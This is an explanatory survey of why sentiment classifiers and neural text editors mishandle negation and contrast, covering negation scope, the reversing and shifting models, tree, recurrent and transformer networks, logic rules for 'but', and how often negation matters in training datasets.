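# Negation errors in neural sentiment classifiers and text editors, and how they are diagnosed

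## What negation does to sentiment and what counts as a flipped-polarity error

Sentiment analysis is the automatic detection of opinion in text. A sentiment classifier labels a piece of text, such as a hotel review, usually as positive or negative and sometimes as neutral. Companies use classifiers to track customer opinion of their products, and political analysts use them to track public discussion. *Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, 2016), an overview from linguistics, divides the methods into two families. A lexicon-based classifier looks words up in a dictionary of sentiment values ("excellent" +5, "terrible" −5) and combines the values by rule. A machine-learning classifier uses texts that people have already labelled to learn which features go with each label. Neural models belong to the second family. They are networks of numerical parameters that training adjusts to fit examples.

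Neural models can also edit text, for example by shortening, simplifying or paraphrasing a sentence. Most such edits should preserve the meaning. Sentiment transfer is the exception, because the user wants to reverse the sentiment but keep the subject matter, such as by turning a complaint about a restaurant's staff into praise for them.

Sentences like "The staff was not friendly" are difficult for both tasks because the only word with a strong sentiment of its own, "friendly", is positive, but the sentence is a complaint. Researchers use the word "polarity" in two senses. Sentiment polarity is whether a text is positive or negative about its subject. The polarity of a statement is whether it affirms or negates something. For example, "The staff was not rude" is a negated statement with mildly positive sentiment, while "The staff was rude" is an affirmative statement with negative sentiment.

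### Cues and their scope

A negation cue is the word or word part that negates, such as "not", "never", "without" or "un-". Its scope is the part of the sentence that it applies to. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) defines scope more precisely as the area of the sentence whose truth value the cue reverses. Annotators still mark the boundaries of scopes differently. *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) explains that the guidelines for a corpus of Conan Doyle stories include the subject (such as "the staff") in the scope and exclude the cue, unlike those for BioScope, a corpus of biomedical texts.

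"Not" accounts for 57% of cue occurrences and "no" for another 21% in the count reported in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*. The remaining fifth or so is a wide mix of cues. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) merges two existing lists into one of 214 cues, some of them several words long, such as "no longer". It also observes that existing negation corpora often cover only a handful of the frequent cues, so a good score on such a corpus mostly reflects how well a model handles "not".

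Affixal negation is negation by a prefix or suffix, as in "unhelpful" or "useless". A reviewer who calls a film "unworthy" of its star is making the same complaint as one who calls it "not worthy" of him. Spelling doesn't reliably identify affixal negation. For example, "absence" begins with the same letter as "atypical", but *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* classes it as a single-word cue with no negating prefix. Wiegand, Balahur and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Survey on the Role of Negation in Sentiment Analysis* that the problem is small for common words, because a dictionary can list "flawless" with its own positive value. New words like "not-so-nice" may not be in any dictionary, and software then has to split them into their parts.

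An irrelevant negation has a scope that excludes the words expressing the sentiment. In "The staff, who did not wear uniforms, was friendly", "not" applies only to the uniforms, so the praise is unchanged. Other uses of "not" negate nothing. In "Not only is this phone expensive but it is also heavy", an example from Wiegand and colleagues, the phone is still expensive and the opinion stays negative. "Not just" and "not to mention" work the same way.

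Scope can also cross a clause boundary. In "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", the cue attaches to "think", but the writer means that the film is rather dull. Linguists call this negation raising because the cue has moved up out of the clause where it belongs. Five words separate "don't" from "interesting", so a program that looks for negation only immediately around a sentiment word will miss it.

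### Why "not terrible" is not "excellent"

Suppose a program has found the cue and its scope. It still needs to know what the negation does to the sentiment. The simplest answer is that it inverts it. Under this reversing hypothesis, if *s(w)* is the sentiment score of a word *w*, then

*s*(not *w*) = −*s(w)*.

The competing shifting hypothesis moves the score a fixed distance *b* towards the opposite side:

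*s*(not *w*) = *s(w)* − sign(*s(w)*) × *b*,

where sign(*s(w)*) is +1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative one. Taboada's group built the shifting rule into its own lexicon-based system, with *b* = 4 on a scale from −5 to +5. "Terrible" (−5) then gives "not terrible" (−1), a long way short of "excellent" (+5), where the reversing rule would have put it. That matches ordinary intuition much better, since a film that is not terrible is seldom a masterpiece.

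Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, tested both hypotheses against human judgement. They showed people four words or short phrases at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative. A term's score is the share of times people chose it as most positive minus the share of times they chose it as most negative, so scores run from −1 to +1. On average, adding a negator lowered the score of a positive word by 0.926 (265 pairs) and raised the score of a negative word by 0.791 (71 pairs). For strongly positive or negative words, the shift is much smaller than full inversion would require.

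Neither formula fits, as three words with similar scores show. The last column of the table gives the score people assigned to the word after "never". The shifting column is calculated from the average of 0.926.

| Word | Score alone | Reversing predicts | Shifting predicts | Actual score with "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.556 | −0.556 | −0.370 | −0.542 |
| easy | 0.598 | −0.598 | −0.328 | −0.112 |
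| better | 0.486 | −0.486 | −0.440 | +0.666 |

The score for "never good" is almost exactly what inversion would predict. "Never easy" is barely negative, and "never better" is high praise, because English speakers use it to mean that things are at their best. The cue matters too: "will not be" lowers a positive word's score by 1.066 points on average, and "never" by only 0.650. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014) came to a similar conclusion in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*. They used 2,261 negated phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences in which people scored every phrase. Inversion and a fixed shift were both poor estimators, and giving each cue its own shift improved the fit.

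Experiments on readers also find a shift. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024), 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" word by word and used a mouse to rate them on a scale, for instance from bad to good. After a negated adjective, the cursor first moved towards the adjective's side of the scale. About 700 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, it turned towards the opposite side, but it never reached the position of the opposite word. A second group of 55 people, who received no feedback on their ratings, showed the same pattern.

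Negation also shifts positive adjectives further than negative ones. Readers take "not interesting" to mean "uninteresting" more readily than they take "not uninteresting" to mean "interesting". *The polarity asymmetry of negative strengthening* (Mazzarella and Gotzner, 2021) reports two experiments in which the adjective's own polarity, rather than politeness, accounted for this difference. Politeness is the usual explanation because "not interesting" is a softer way to criticize. Earlier studies disagree about the extent of the asymmetry. Colston (1999) found that people who expected a good outcome judged "not exciting" to be as negative as "boring". Another study found that negation weakened both kinds of adjective, with no asymmetry, but its participants rated both versions of a sentence on one scale, which may have encouraged them to give different ratings. The asymmetry also holds only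 for moderate words; "not ecstatic", for example, need not mean "miserable".

"Not good" is close in meaning to "bad", while "not terrible" is roughly neutral. "Not friendly" works like "not good". Hardly anyone would read "The staff was not friendly" as neutral, let alone as praise, so the sentence is a fair test for a machine.

### Contrast

Contrast joins two clauses of opposing sentiment with a word such as "but". The clause after "but" usually determines the overall sentiment, because writers tend to concede a point first and then make the one they care about. "The service was slow, but the staff was friendly" leaves a better impression than "The staff was friendly, but the service was slow", although both report the same facts.

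In *Universal, Unsupervised (Rule-Based), Uncovered Sentiment Analysis*, Vilares, Gómez-Rodríguez and Alonso (2016) describe a program that parses a sentence's grammar and cuts the value of the clause before "but" by a quarter. For "He is not very handsome, but he has something that I really like", it starts with "handsome" at 4, and "very" raises that to 5. Then "not" lowers it by 4 to 1, and "but" reduces it to 0.75. In the other clause, "really" raises "like" from 1 to 1.15. The total is 1.90, which is correctly positive, but it would also have been positive without the discount for "but", at 2.15. The shifting rule had already left "not very handsome" slightly positive, which few readers would accept.

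"But" also marks a boundary for negation. Wiegand and colleagues give the example of someone who does not like a phone's design "but" finds some of its new functions intriguing. The negation applies to "like" but not to "intriguing". A clause after "but" can also undo earlier praise without any ordinary negation cue, as in "Perhaps it is a great phone, but I fail to see why".

### Three ways to get it backwards

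A flipped-polarity error is any of three mistakes, all of which can occur with the sentence "The staff was not friendly." One is a misreading, in which a classifier gives a text the opposite of its true sentiment, such as labeling this sentence positive.

An unwanted reversal is an edit that should preserve a sentence's meaning but reverses it. For example, if a user asks for a shorter version of "The staff was not friendly" and the editor drops "not", the result, "The staff was friendly", is shorter and fluent but false.

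A failed reversal is an edit that should flip the sentiment but leaves it unchanged or contradictory. For example, a user asks for a positive version of a complaint and gets "The staff was not great". The editor has replaced one favourable adjective with another but kept "not", so the sentence is still a complaint. An output like "The staff was not friendly and very welcoming" is also a failed reversal because it contradicts itself.

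Whether a reversal of sentiment is an error depends on what the user requested, so the output alone isn't enough to identify one. If an editor turns a negative sentence into "The staff was friendly," that is an error when the user asked for a shorter sentence but correct when the user asked for a positive one.

The uneven effect of negation also limits what should count as an error. A classifier that labels "The food was not terrible" neutral has not made one. Changing "not terrible" to "fine" does not reverse the sentiment, but changing it to "terrible" does.

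### Rules before neural networks

Programs handled negation long before neural networks became the usual method, and Wiegand and colleagues surveyed the earlier methods in 2010. Many early classifiers used a "bag of words", a list of the words in a text without their order. In such a list, "friendly" counts as praise whether or not "not" came before it. The standard fix, which Pang and colleagues used in 2002, was to tag every word between a negation cue and the next punctuation mark. "I do not like this new Nokia model" became "I do not NOT_like NOT_this NOT_new NOT_Nokia NOT_model", so the classifier learned separately what "like" and "NOT_like" indicate.

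The NOT_ tag brought a negligible gain. The classifier treats "like" and "NOT_like" as unrelated, so nothing it learns about one applies to the other. The tag is also added to words with no sentiment, such as "Nokia", and most tagged words appear only once or twice in the training texts. The weakness was hard to see in long reviews, because a classifier can misread one or two negated opinions out of twenty and still label the review correctly, whereas the same mistake in a single sentence can make its label wrong.

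Lexicon-based systems could handle negation more directly, by inverting the value of the negated word. In the model that Polanyi and Zaenen proposed in 2004, "clever" at +2 became "not clever" at −2. That model was never implemented. Kennedy and Inkpen evaluated a nearly identical one a year later, counting a word as negated only if the cue stood directly before it, and even this crude method helped. But inversion runs into the problem with "not terrible", and it requires finding the scope of the negation first.

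Every simple rule for the scope of a negation fails on some ordinary sentence. Inverting everything up to the next comma or full stop turns "excellent" into a criticism in "The staff was not rude and the food was excellent". Wilson and colleagues (2005) looked for a cue among the four words before a sentiment word, which misses the "don't" in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film". They knew that cues could be further away, so they added a separate check for negated subjects, as in "No politically prudent Israeli could support either of them". In German, the cue may come after the word it negates ("Peter mag den Kuchen nicht", literally "Peter likes the cake not"), so a rule that only looks ahead from the cue misses that word.

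In 2009 Jia and colleagues improved the rules for finding a negation's scope, meaning the words it affects. They ended the scope at words such as "because" and "unless" that open a new clause, used a parser for harder cases, and excluded phrases in which "not" does not negate. On single sentences, their method beat treating either a fixed window of words or the whole sentence as negated. These rules don't determine how much a negation changes the sentiment of the words in its scope. Because "never" affects "good", "easy" and "better" so differently, Kiritchenko and Mohammad concluded that learning the effect from data looked more promising than writing fixed rules for it.

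## How sentiment classifiers combine negation and contrast with other words

The simplest classifier that learns from data gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, use this form for all their models:

*score* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Here *x* is 1 if a word occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is the learned weight of that word, and *b* is a constant. The classifier labels the text positive if the score is above zero and negative if it is below zero.

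A model that only adds word weights to a bias *b*, and that scores "good" as positive and "bad" as negative, cannot get both "not good" and "not bad" right. Suppose *b* is 0, "good" weighs +2, "bad" weighs −2, and "not" weighs *n*. Then "not good" scores *n* + 2, which is negative only if *n* is below −2, and "not bad" scores *n* − 2, which is positive only if *n* is above 2.

1. "Not good" is negative, so *n* + 2 < 0, which means *n* < −2.
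2. "Not bad" is positive, so *n* − 2 > 0, which means *n* > +2.
3. No number is both below −2 and above +2.

Changing the word weights doesn't help, because "not" adds the same *n* to every text that contains it. It therefore moves "good" and "bad" in the same direction, whereas participants in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study rated negated positive words lower and negated negative words higher. The classifier can't capture contrast either, because "slow but friendly" and "friendly but slow" contain the same words and so always get the same score.

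These models still do well on long texts. In *Thumbs up?*, the 2002 study that used the NOT_ tag, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tested three word-weight classifiers on film reviews, and the best classified 82.9% correctly. Word lists that two graduate students wrote by hand classified 58% and 64% correctly.

### Word pairs

A classifier can avoid this contradiction by also giving weights to pairs of neighbouring words. If "good" weighs +2, "bad" −2, "not" 0, the pair "not good" −3 and the pair "not bad" +3, then "not good" scores 2 − 3 = −1 and "not bad" scores −2 + 3 = +1.

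Adding pairs of adjacent words improved every sentiment result that Wang and Manning reported. A Naive Bayes classifier's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 79.0% on single sentences from film reviews, and a support vector machine's rose from 87.0% to 89.2% on full-length reviews. Adding triples of words made the results slightly worse.

A word pair gets a reliable weight only if it occurs often enough in training. Pang and colleagues kept only the most frequent pairs, all of which occurred at least seven times in 1,400 reviews, so a pair that occurred six times had no weight. For a phrase like "not scintillating", the classifier then has only the separate weights of "not" and "scintillating", and the proof applies again. Larger collections help only a little. Wang and Manning's film sentences have a vocabulary of about 21,000 words, which makes 441 million possible pairs, but the 10,662 sentences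 contain only about 213,000 pairs. The weight of "not good" also doesn't affect "not great", since the classifier treats the two as unrelated.

Pairs also join only neighbouring words. One of the positive film sentences contains the phrase "not an inhumane monster", whose pairs are "not an", "an inhumane" and "inhumane monster". None of these pairs links "not" to the word it negates.

Hand-written reversal rules can bridge that gap, but two systems that combined such rules with a sentiment dictionary were only about 63% accurate on the same film sentences. Learning which words matter improved accuracy far more than handling negation did.

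### Combining words along a parse tree

Neural networks replace each word's single weight with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Words with similar effects can have similar vectors, so training on "good" can also improve how the network handles "great". The remaining problem is how to combine the vectors.

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, combined them along a parse tree, a diagram that groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases. For "not very good" the procedure is as follows:

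1. A parser groups "very" with "good", and then "not" with "very good".
2. The network combines the vectors of "very" (*b*) and "good" (*c*) into a new vector *p*₁ of the same length.
3. It combines the vector of "not" (*a*) with *p*₁ by the same formula, which gives *p*₂.
4. At every word and phrase, a small classifier turns the vector into probabilities for five labels, from very negative to very positive.

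The tree supplies the scope. "Not" meets the whole phrase that it applies to, however long that phrase is.

In the older recursive network, the formula in steps 2 and 3 is

*p* = tanh(*W*[*b*; *c*]),

where [*b*; *c*] is the two vectors laid end to end, *W* is a grid of learned weights, and tanh squashes each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1. Before the squashing, this is another weighted sum. "Not" contributes one fixed amount and "good" another, and only the tanh lets either affect what the other does. The recursive neural tensor network adds a second term:

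*p* = tanh([*b*; *c*]ᵀ *V* [*b*; *c*] + *W*[*b*; *c*])

*V* is a stack of grids, one for each number in the output. Each grid gives a weighted sum of the products of all pairs of numbers in [*b*; *c*].

A toy version with two numbers per word shows why the products matter. The first number is the word's sentiment and the second is its negation, so "good" is (2, 0), "bad" is (−2, 0) and "not" is (0, 1). The sentiment of a two-word phrase, before squashing, is the second word's sentiment minus 1.5 times the product of that sentiment and the first word's negation. "Not good" then gets 2 − 1.5 × 2 × 1 = −1, and "not bad" gets −2 − 1.5 × (−2) × 1 = +1. The same weights handle both phrases, as well as "not great" and any other pair with similar vectors, including pairs that never occurred in training.

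The matrix-vector network, an intermediate design, gives every word its own matrix, which multiplies the neighbouring word's vector. This also lets "not" transform "good", but the number of parameters grows with the vocabulary, whereas the tensor network uses one formula for all words.

Socher's group built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank to train these networks, and Zhu and colleagues later took their negated phrases from it. A parser split its 11,855 sentences into 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions, and saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence would not influence them. The network is therefore corrected at every level of the tree. It can learn from separate ratings of "very good" and "not very good", whereas a label on the whole sentence would not show which word was responsible.

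On whole sentences, the tensor network labelled 85.4% correctly as positive or negative. Three smaller tests looked at negation and contrast directly.

The first test used 21 positive sentences and their negated versions. A model passed if it correctly changed its label from positive to negative. One sentence describes a film as among "the most compelling variations" on its theme, and the negated version replaces "most" with "least".

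A model could pass that test by rating any sentence more negative when it was negated, so the second test negated negative sentences. Because "not terrible" need not mean "good", a model passed if negation lowered the probability it gave to the negative labels.

The third test used 131 sentences of the form "X but Y" in which X and Y differ in sentiment. A model had to label both X and Y correctly and give the phrase "but Y" the same sentiment as Y.

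| Model | Whole sentences | Negated positive | Negated negative | "X but Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with word pairs | 83.1% | 19.0% | 27.3% | 27% |
| Recursive network | 82.4% | 33.3% | 45.5% | 36% |
| Matrix-vector network | 82.9% | 52.4% | 54.6% | 37% |
| Tensor network | 85.4% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 41% |

The word-pair classifier beats two of the three tree networks at classifying whole sentences but comes last on every test of negation and contrast. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model handles "not", because the sentiment of most sentences doesn't depend on that word.

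The models rank in the same order in all three tests, but the test sets are small. In the set of 21 sentences, 71.4% is 15 correct and 52.4% is 11, so the tensor network got only four more right than the next-best model. The percentages for negated negative sentences are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests a set of 11 or 22. For those sentences, the size of the effect is better evidence than the percentages. On average, negation raised the non-negative probability by 0.35 in the tensor network and changed it by no more than 0.01 in the other three models. All four models still had difficulty with contrast.

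### Doing without the tree

Parsers make mistakes and phrase-by-phrase ratings are expensive, so researchers also tried networks that process a sentence as a plain sequence. The best of these were almost as accurate as networks that use a parse tree. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, adapted the LSTM, a popular sequence network, to follow a parse tree. Their tree version scored 88.0% on the treebank's positive-or-negative task, compared with 87.5% for an LSTM that processed the sentence in both directions and 84.9% for one that processed it only from left to right.

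Sequence networks of this kind are recurrent. They keep a single vector, the hidden state, and update it after each word using only the old state and the new word. After the last word, a weighted sum of the state's numbers gives the sentiment. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, worked out how one of them, a gated recurrent unit trained on Yelp reviews, handles "not":

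1. Words like "good" and "bad" move the state back and forth along a line. Its position on the line is a running total of the sentiment so far, so up to this point the network is only adding.
2. "Not" pushes the state off the line, to one side.
3. While the state is off the line, the words that follow have a different effect. Positive words raise the total less or lower it, and negative words lower it less or raise it.
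4. The state drifts back to the line over the next five to ten words, and the effect of "not" fades with it.

Erasing the sideways part of the network's state after every word confirmed this. The network still added up sentiment words but no longer responded properly to modifiers. Shuffling the words of each review lowered accuracy by about four percentage points and left the network close to a plain word-weight model.

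Accounting for negation and similar effects improves accuracy on long reviews only slightly. On Yelp reviews, the word-weight model got 93.57% and the recurrent network 95.84%. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added fading effects of modifier words, and of the beginning and end of a review, to the word-weight model, its accuracy rose to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap.

The fading effect only crudely approximates scope, since it depends on distance and not on grammar. It has two components, which on average fall to about 37% of their strength after 2.6 and 4.3 words. In "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", "interesting" comes six words after "don't", so the faster component would be down to a tenth of its strength and the slower one to a quarter. These rates come from runs in which blank padding followed the modifier, so real words may make the fading faster or slower.

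Transformers process all the words of a sentence at once, in a series of layers, without a tree or a running state. Within a layer, a step called attention compares the vector of each word with the vectors of all the others, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the vectors in those proportions. A small network then processes each mixture separately. In "The staff was not friendly", the vector for "friendly" takes in part of the vector for "not", and after several layers it can represent friendliness that the writer denies. The weights depend on both words and multiply what passes between them, so "not" can change the effect of "friendly", much as it can in the tensor network. A cue such as "don't" can affect a distant word such as "interesting" as directly as it can affect its neighbour. But the design doesn't specify which words a cue should affect, so the network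 has to learn this from its training text.

Transformers replaced tree and recurrent classifiers. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to predict hidden words in a very large amount of ordinary text, and then needed only a modest set of labelled examples to become a classifier. Developers now mostly adapt a pretrained transformer like BERT or instruct a large language model to label the text.

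Trees made one notable return in *SentiBERT* (Yin, Meng and Chang, 2020), which puts a tree on top of BERT. The model builds a vector for each phrase as a weighted mix of its words' vectors, then refines it with the vectors of the two smaller phrases that form it. Training includes predicting the sentiment of every phrase in the treebank.

SentiBERT's tree layers improved accuracy less than BERT's pretraining did. On the positive-or-negative task, accuracy was 92.78% for SentiBERT, 92.39% for plain BERT, and 86.57% for the tree layers without BERT. On individual phrases, with five labels, adding the tree layers to BERT raised accuracy from 64.53% to 68.31%. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version, reduced this gain from 3.8 points to 1.3.

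The tree helped most with phrases whose sentiment differed from that of both their parts. On these, SentiBERT was about 15 points more accurate than a version of BERT that averages the word vectors. Yin's group also found that SentiBERT's lead over the averaging version grew with the number of negation words, from the 1,825 test sentences with none to the 325 with one and the 34 with two or more. The last group is very small, though, and accuracy was measured on every phrase in a sentence, including phrases that the negation doesn't affect.

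One test of contrast uses triplets made up of "X but Y", X and Y, where X and Y differ in sentiment. A triplet counts as correct only if the model labels all three parts correctly as positive, negative or neutral. SentiBERT got 30.7% of triplets right and the averaging version of BERT got 26.1%. Versions that use the parse tree in other ways scored between 28.5% and 29.8%. These scores look worse than they are, because a model that labels each part correctly two times in three, independently, gets all three right only about 30% of the time. Even so, a model that scores over 92% on whole sentences still mislabelled at least one part of most triplets.

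### The clause after "but"

Since the clause after "but" usually determines the sentiment of the sentence, a developer could also write that into the classifier as a rule. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, did so for a convolutional network, which slides small filters over a few words at a time and keeps each filter's strongest response. For a sentence of the form "A but B", the rule requires the sentiment of the whole to match the sentiment of B. They made it a matter of degree. If the network gives clause B alone a probability *s* of being positive, then the label "positive" satisfies the rule to the degree *r* = (1 + *s*)/2, and the label "negative" to the degree *r* = (2 − *s*)/2. The corrected probability *q* of a label *y* is then proportional to

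*p*(*y*) × exp(−6 × (1 − *r*(*y*))),

where *p*(*y*) is the network's original probability for the whole sentence.

Suppose the network gives "The staff was friendly, but the service was slow" a 70% chance of being positive, and "the service was slow" alone a 20% chance. The label "positive" then has *r* = 0.6 and "negative" has *r* = 0.9. The correction lowers the full sentence's chance of being positive from 70% to 28%.

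Hu's group used the rule in two ways. In projection, the formula corrects a trained network's probabilities each time it makes a prediction. In distillation, the network (the "student") learns during training to match both the true labels and the corrected probabilities (the "teacher"). If distillation works, the network's weights encode the rule, so it doesn't need to be applied after training. The group reported that accuracy on the treebank rose from 87.2% to 88.8% with distillation and to 89.3% with both methods. Discarding everything before "but" gave 87.3%.

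Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, doubted these gains because a network's accuracy also depends on the random numbers it starts from. They trained the same plain convolutional network 100 times using only sentence-level labels, and its accuracy ranged from 83.47% to 87.20%, a wider spread than the reported improvement. They then repeated Hu's experiment with the original code and averaged 100 runs of each version.

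| Use of the rule | Reported by Hu and colleagues | Average of 100 runs | Average on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Distillation only | 88.8% | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Projection only | 87.9% | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Both | 89.3% | 88.77% | 89.13% |

Applying the rule at prediction time, known as projection, raised accuracy on "A but B" sentences by more than nine points. Distillation, which was claimed to train the rule into the network, added 0.3 points overall and no notable gain once projection was in use, so the results do not support that claim.

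Krishna's group got a similar improvement without a rule. They gave the convolutional network word vectors from ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. With labels for whole sentences only, accuracy on "A but B" sentences rose from 78.69% to 86.51%. Adding projection raised it to 87.20%, a difference that was not statistically significant, so ELMo's training on large amounts of ordinary text had already supplied most of what the rule was meant to add. Of the 53 or so extra test sentences that the network got right with ELMo, about 32 contained a negation or an "A but B" structure, although such sentences make up only a quarter of the test set.

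To check whether readers agree with the labels, Krishna's group had nine people rate each of the 447 test sentences that contained a negation or an "A but B" structure. Seven of the nine called "the fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious" neutral, though the rule makes it negative. Another review calls the film *Wasabi* slight fare, "but it should go down smoothly enough with popcorn". The treebank labels it positive, in line with the rule, while the readers leaned clearly negative. As the group removed sentences on which readers disagreed, projection helped less, and on the clearest sentences it lowered average accuracy. Part of its benefit therefore came from matching the treebank's labels on ambiguous sentences.

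The rule also transfers poorly. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) tested it on customer reviews of products, and accuracy fell both for Hu's distilled network and for the study's own method of building in the rule. Hu's group had reported a 0.7-point gain from distillation on customer reviews.

*Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a more favourable setting for the rule, in which the training labels are unreliable. The training data were 4,999 film-review sentences labelled by 203 crowd workers, who often disagreed, and the rule helped to work out the true labels during training. Averaged over 50 runs, the network scored 78.85% on its own and 79.22% when the rule was also applied at prediction time, compared with 78.47% for the best earlier method. The gains are statistically significant but small, and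 they bring the network almost level with one trained on the correct labels, which scored 79.26%.

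## Why training teaches models to ignore negation, and what retraining changes

A transformer's attention can link "don't" to "interesting" six words later, but a network learns to use that link only if doing so lowers its training error. Training reduces the average error over all labelled examples, so a pattern that seldom changes a label has little influence on the trained model. Negation seldom changes a label in the datasets that most classifiers learn from.

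### How often negation matters

Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, examined eight datasets that researchers use to train and test language models on six tasks, from answering questions to working out what a pronoun refers to. A program trained to find negation cues flagged between 0.8% and 16% of the sentences in seven of the eight, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in ordinary online reviews, conversations and books. The 16% was in the sentiment dataset, SST-2, which is the positive-or-negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

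The group then read negated examples and called a negation important if removing it would change the correct answer. "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" contains an important negation. The "un-" in another review's "unrelenting wretchedness" is unimportant, because the wretchedness is bad with or without it. Of the 263 negated examples they read from SST-2, 63% had only unimportant negation.

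These two figures show roughly how much accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring negation. Of 1,000 sentences, 160 contain a cue, and in about 59 of those the cue decides the label. A classifier that ignored every cue and was otherwise perfect would be right 94% of the time. One that reversed the sentiment at every cue would get the other 101 wrong and be right 90% of the time. To do better than both, a classifier has to work out the scope of each negation, which can add at most six points over ignoring negation. In QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a text answers a question, 97.7% of the negations were unimportant, and ignoring all negations would lower accuracy by about a fifth of a percentage point.

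### What the errors look like

Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, studied the mistakes of four classifiers: a word-weight model, an LSTM that reads in both directions, a network that uses ELMo's word vectors, and BERT. They trained each one separately on six English datasets of news, hotel reviews, film reviews, product reviews, tweets and other short posts, and collected the 1,113 test sentences that all four got wrong. The dataset's own label was wrong in 277 of them, which left 836, or about 12% of the test sentences. They then marked the sentences for features such as negation, sarcasm and idiom.

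They marked negation 97 times, less often than idioms (132) or a mixture of praise and criticism (185). This count doesn't measure how hard negation is, because it leaves out the negated sentences the classifiers got right. So they also compared 100 correctly and incorrectly classified sentences that contained negation.

| | Classified correctly | Classified incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from cue to sentiment word | 2.5 words | 2.7 words |
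| Cue negates a whole clause ("I don't think it is…") | 3% | 8% |
| Irrelevant negation | 80% | 25% |

No negation cue was harder than the others, and distance made almost no difference. The large gap was in irrelevant negation. In 80% of the sentences that the classifiers got right, the negation didn't affect the words that carried the sentiment, so a classifier could ignore it and still give the right label. Barnes and colleagues concluded that classifiers learn to ignore most negation.

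The figures fit that conclusion but do not establish it. A classifier that ignored every negation cue would hardly ever be right about a relevant negation, so nearly all the negated sentences it classified correctly would have irrelevant ones. But if the classifiers got 80% of all negated sentences right, the percentages in the table would mean that they were right on about 93% of the sentences with an irrelevant negation and 52% of those with a relevant one. The second figure is poor, but a classifier that detects "not" and often misjudges its scope would produce similar results. The group took the similar distances as evidence that scope was not the cause. But distance is a weak proxy for scope, and telling a relevant negation from an irrelevant one is itself a scope problem. The misclassified sentences are also unusually hard, because four different models misclassified every one of them.

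Hossain's group had a more direct measure, because they knew which negations mattered. They trained RoBERTa on each dataset and scored it with macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives every label equal weight. On SST-2, RoBERTa scored almost the same on sentences without negation (0.94) as on sentences with it (0.93), but the results change when the negated sentences are split by importance. The counts of important examples below are calculated from the group's percentages.

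| Dataset | Unimportant negations | Important examples | Score, unimportant | Score, important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 63% | about 97 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday questions) | 45.1% | about 101 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 97.4% | about 26 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 97.7% | about 20 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

On film reviews, RoBERTa falls short of a perfect score by nearly three times as much when the negation matters. But it can't be ignoring negation in these reviews, or it would get almost all of those cases wrong.

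The sizes of the drops don't closely follow the incentive either. Training penalizes ignoring negation far less in QQP than in CommonsenseQA, yet the relative drops are similar, at 21% and 24%. Hossain and colleagues call the share of unimportant negations only a weak indicator of the drop. The tasks differ in difficulty, the QQP and QNLI samples are tiny, and RoBERTa had already learned something about "not" from ordinary text before training on any of these datasets. Rarity probably explains part of the problem, but it doesn't predict how bad it will be on a given task.

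### When "not" itself counts as criticism

A classifier can also score well on important negations without processing them as negation. If "not" appears more often in complaints than in praise, the word itself is evidence of a complaint. Suppose a word-weight model gives "friendly" a weight of +2 and "rude" a weight of −2. The table compares a version that gives "not" no weight with one that gives it −3.

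| Sentence | True sentiment | "Not" weighs 0 | "Not" weighs −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff was not friendly | Negative | +2 (wrong) | −1 (right) |
| The staff was not rude | Mildly positive | −2 (wrong) | −5 (wrong) |
| The staff, who did not wear uniforms, was friendly | Positive | +2 (right) | −1 (wrong) |

Which shortcut works better depends on how people write. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, studied reviews of restaurants, films, hotels, Amazon products and scientific papers. Negative reviews contained more negations than positive ones in every dataset, and almost twice as many per sentence in the restaurant, hotel and scientific reviews. They also contained more positive words than negative words, partly because reviewers complain by negating praise ("not clean", "not convincing"). A negation cue directly before a positive word was more common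 in negative reviews than any other combination, and in the negative scientific reviews it was about 20 times as common as a cue before a negative word. A classifier that gives "not" a negative weight therefore gets the most frequent pattern right and errs mainly on rare phrases like "not rude".

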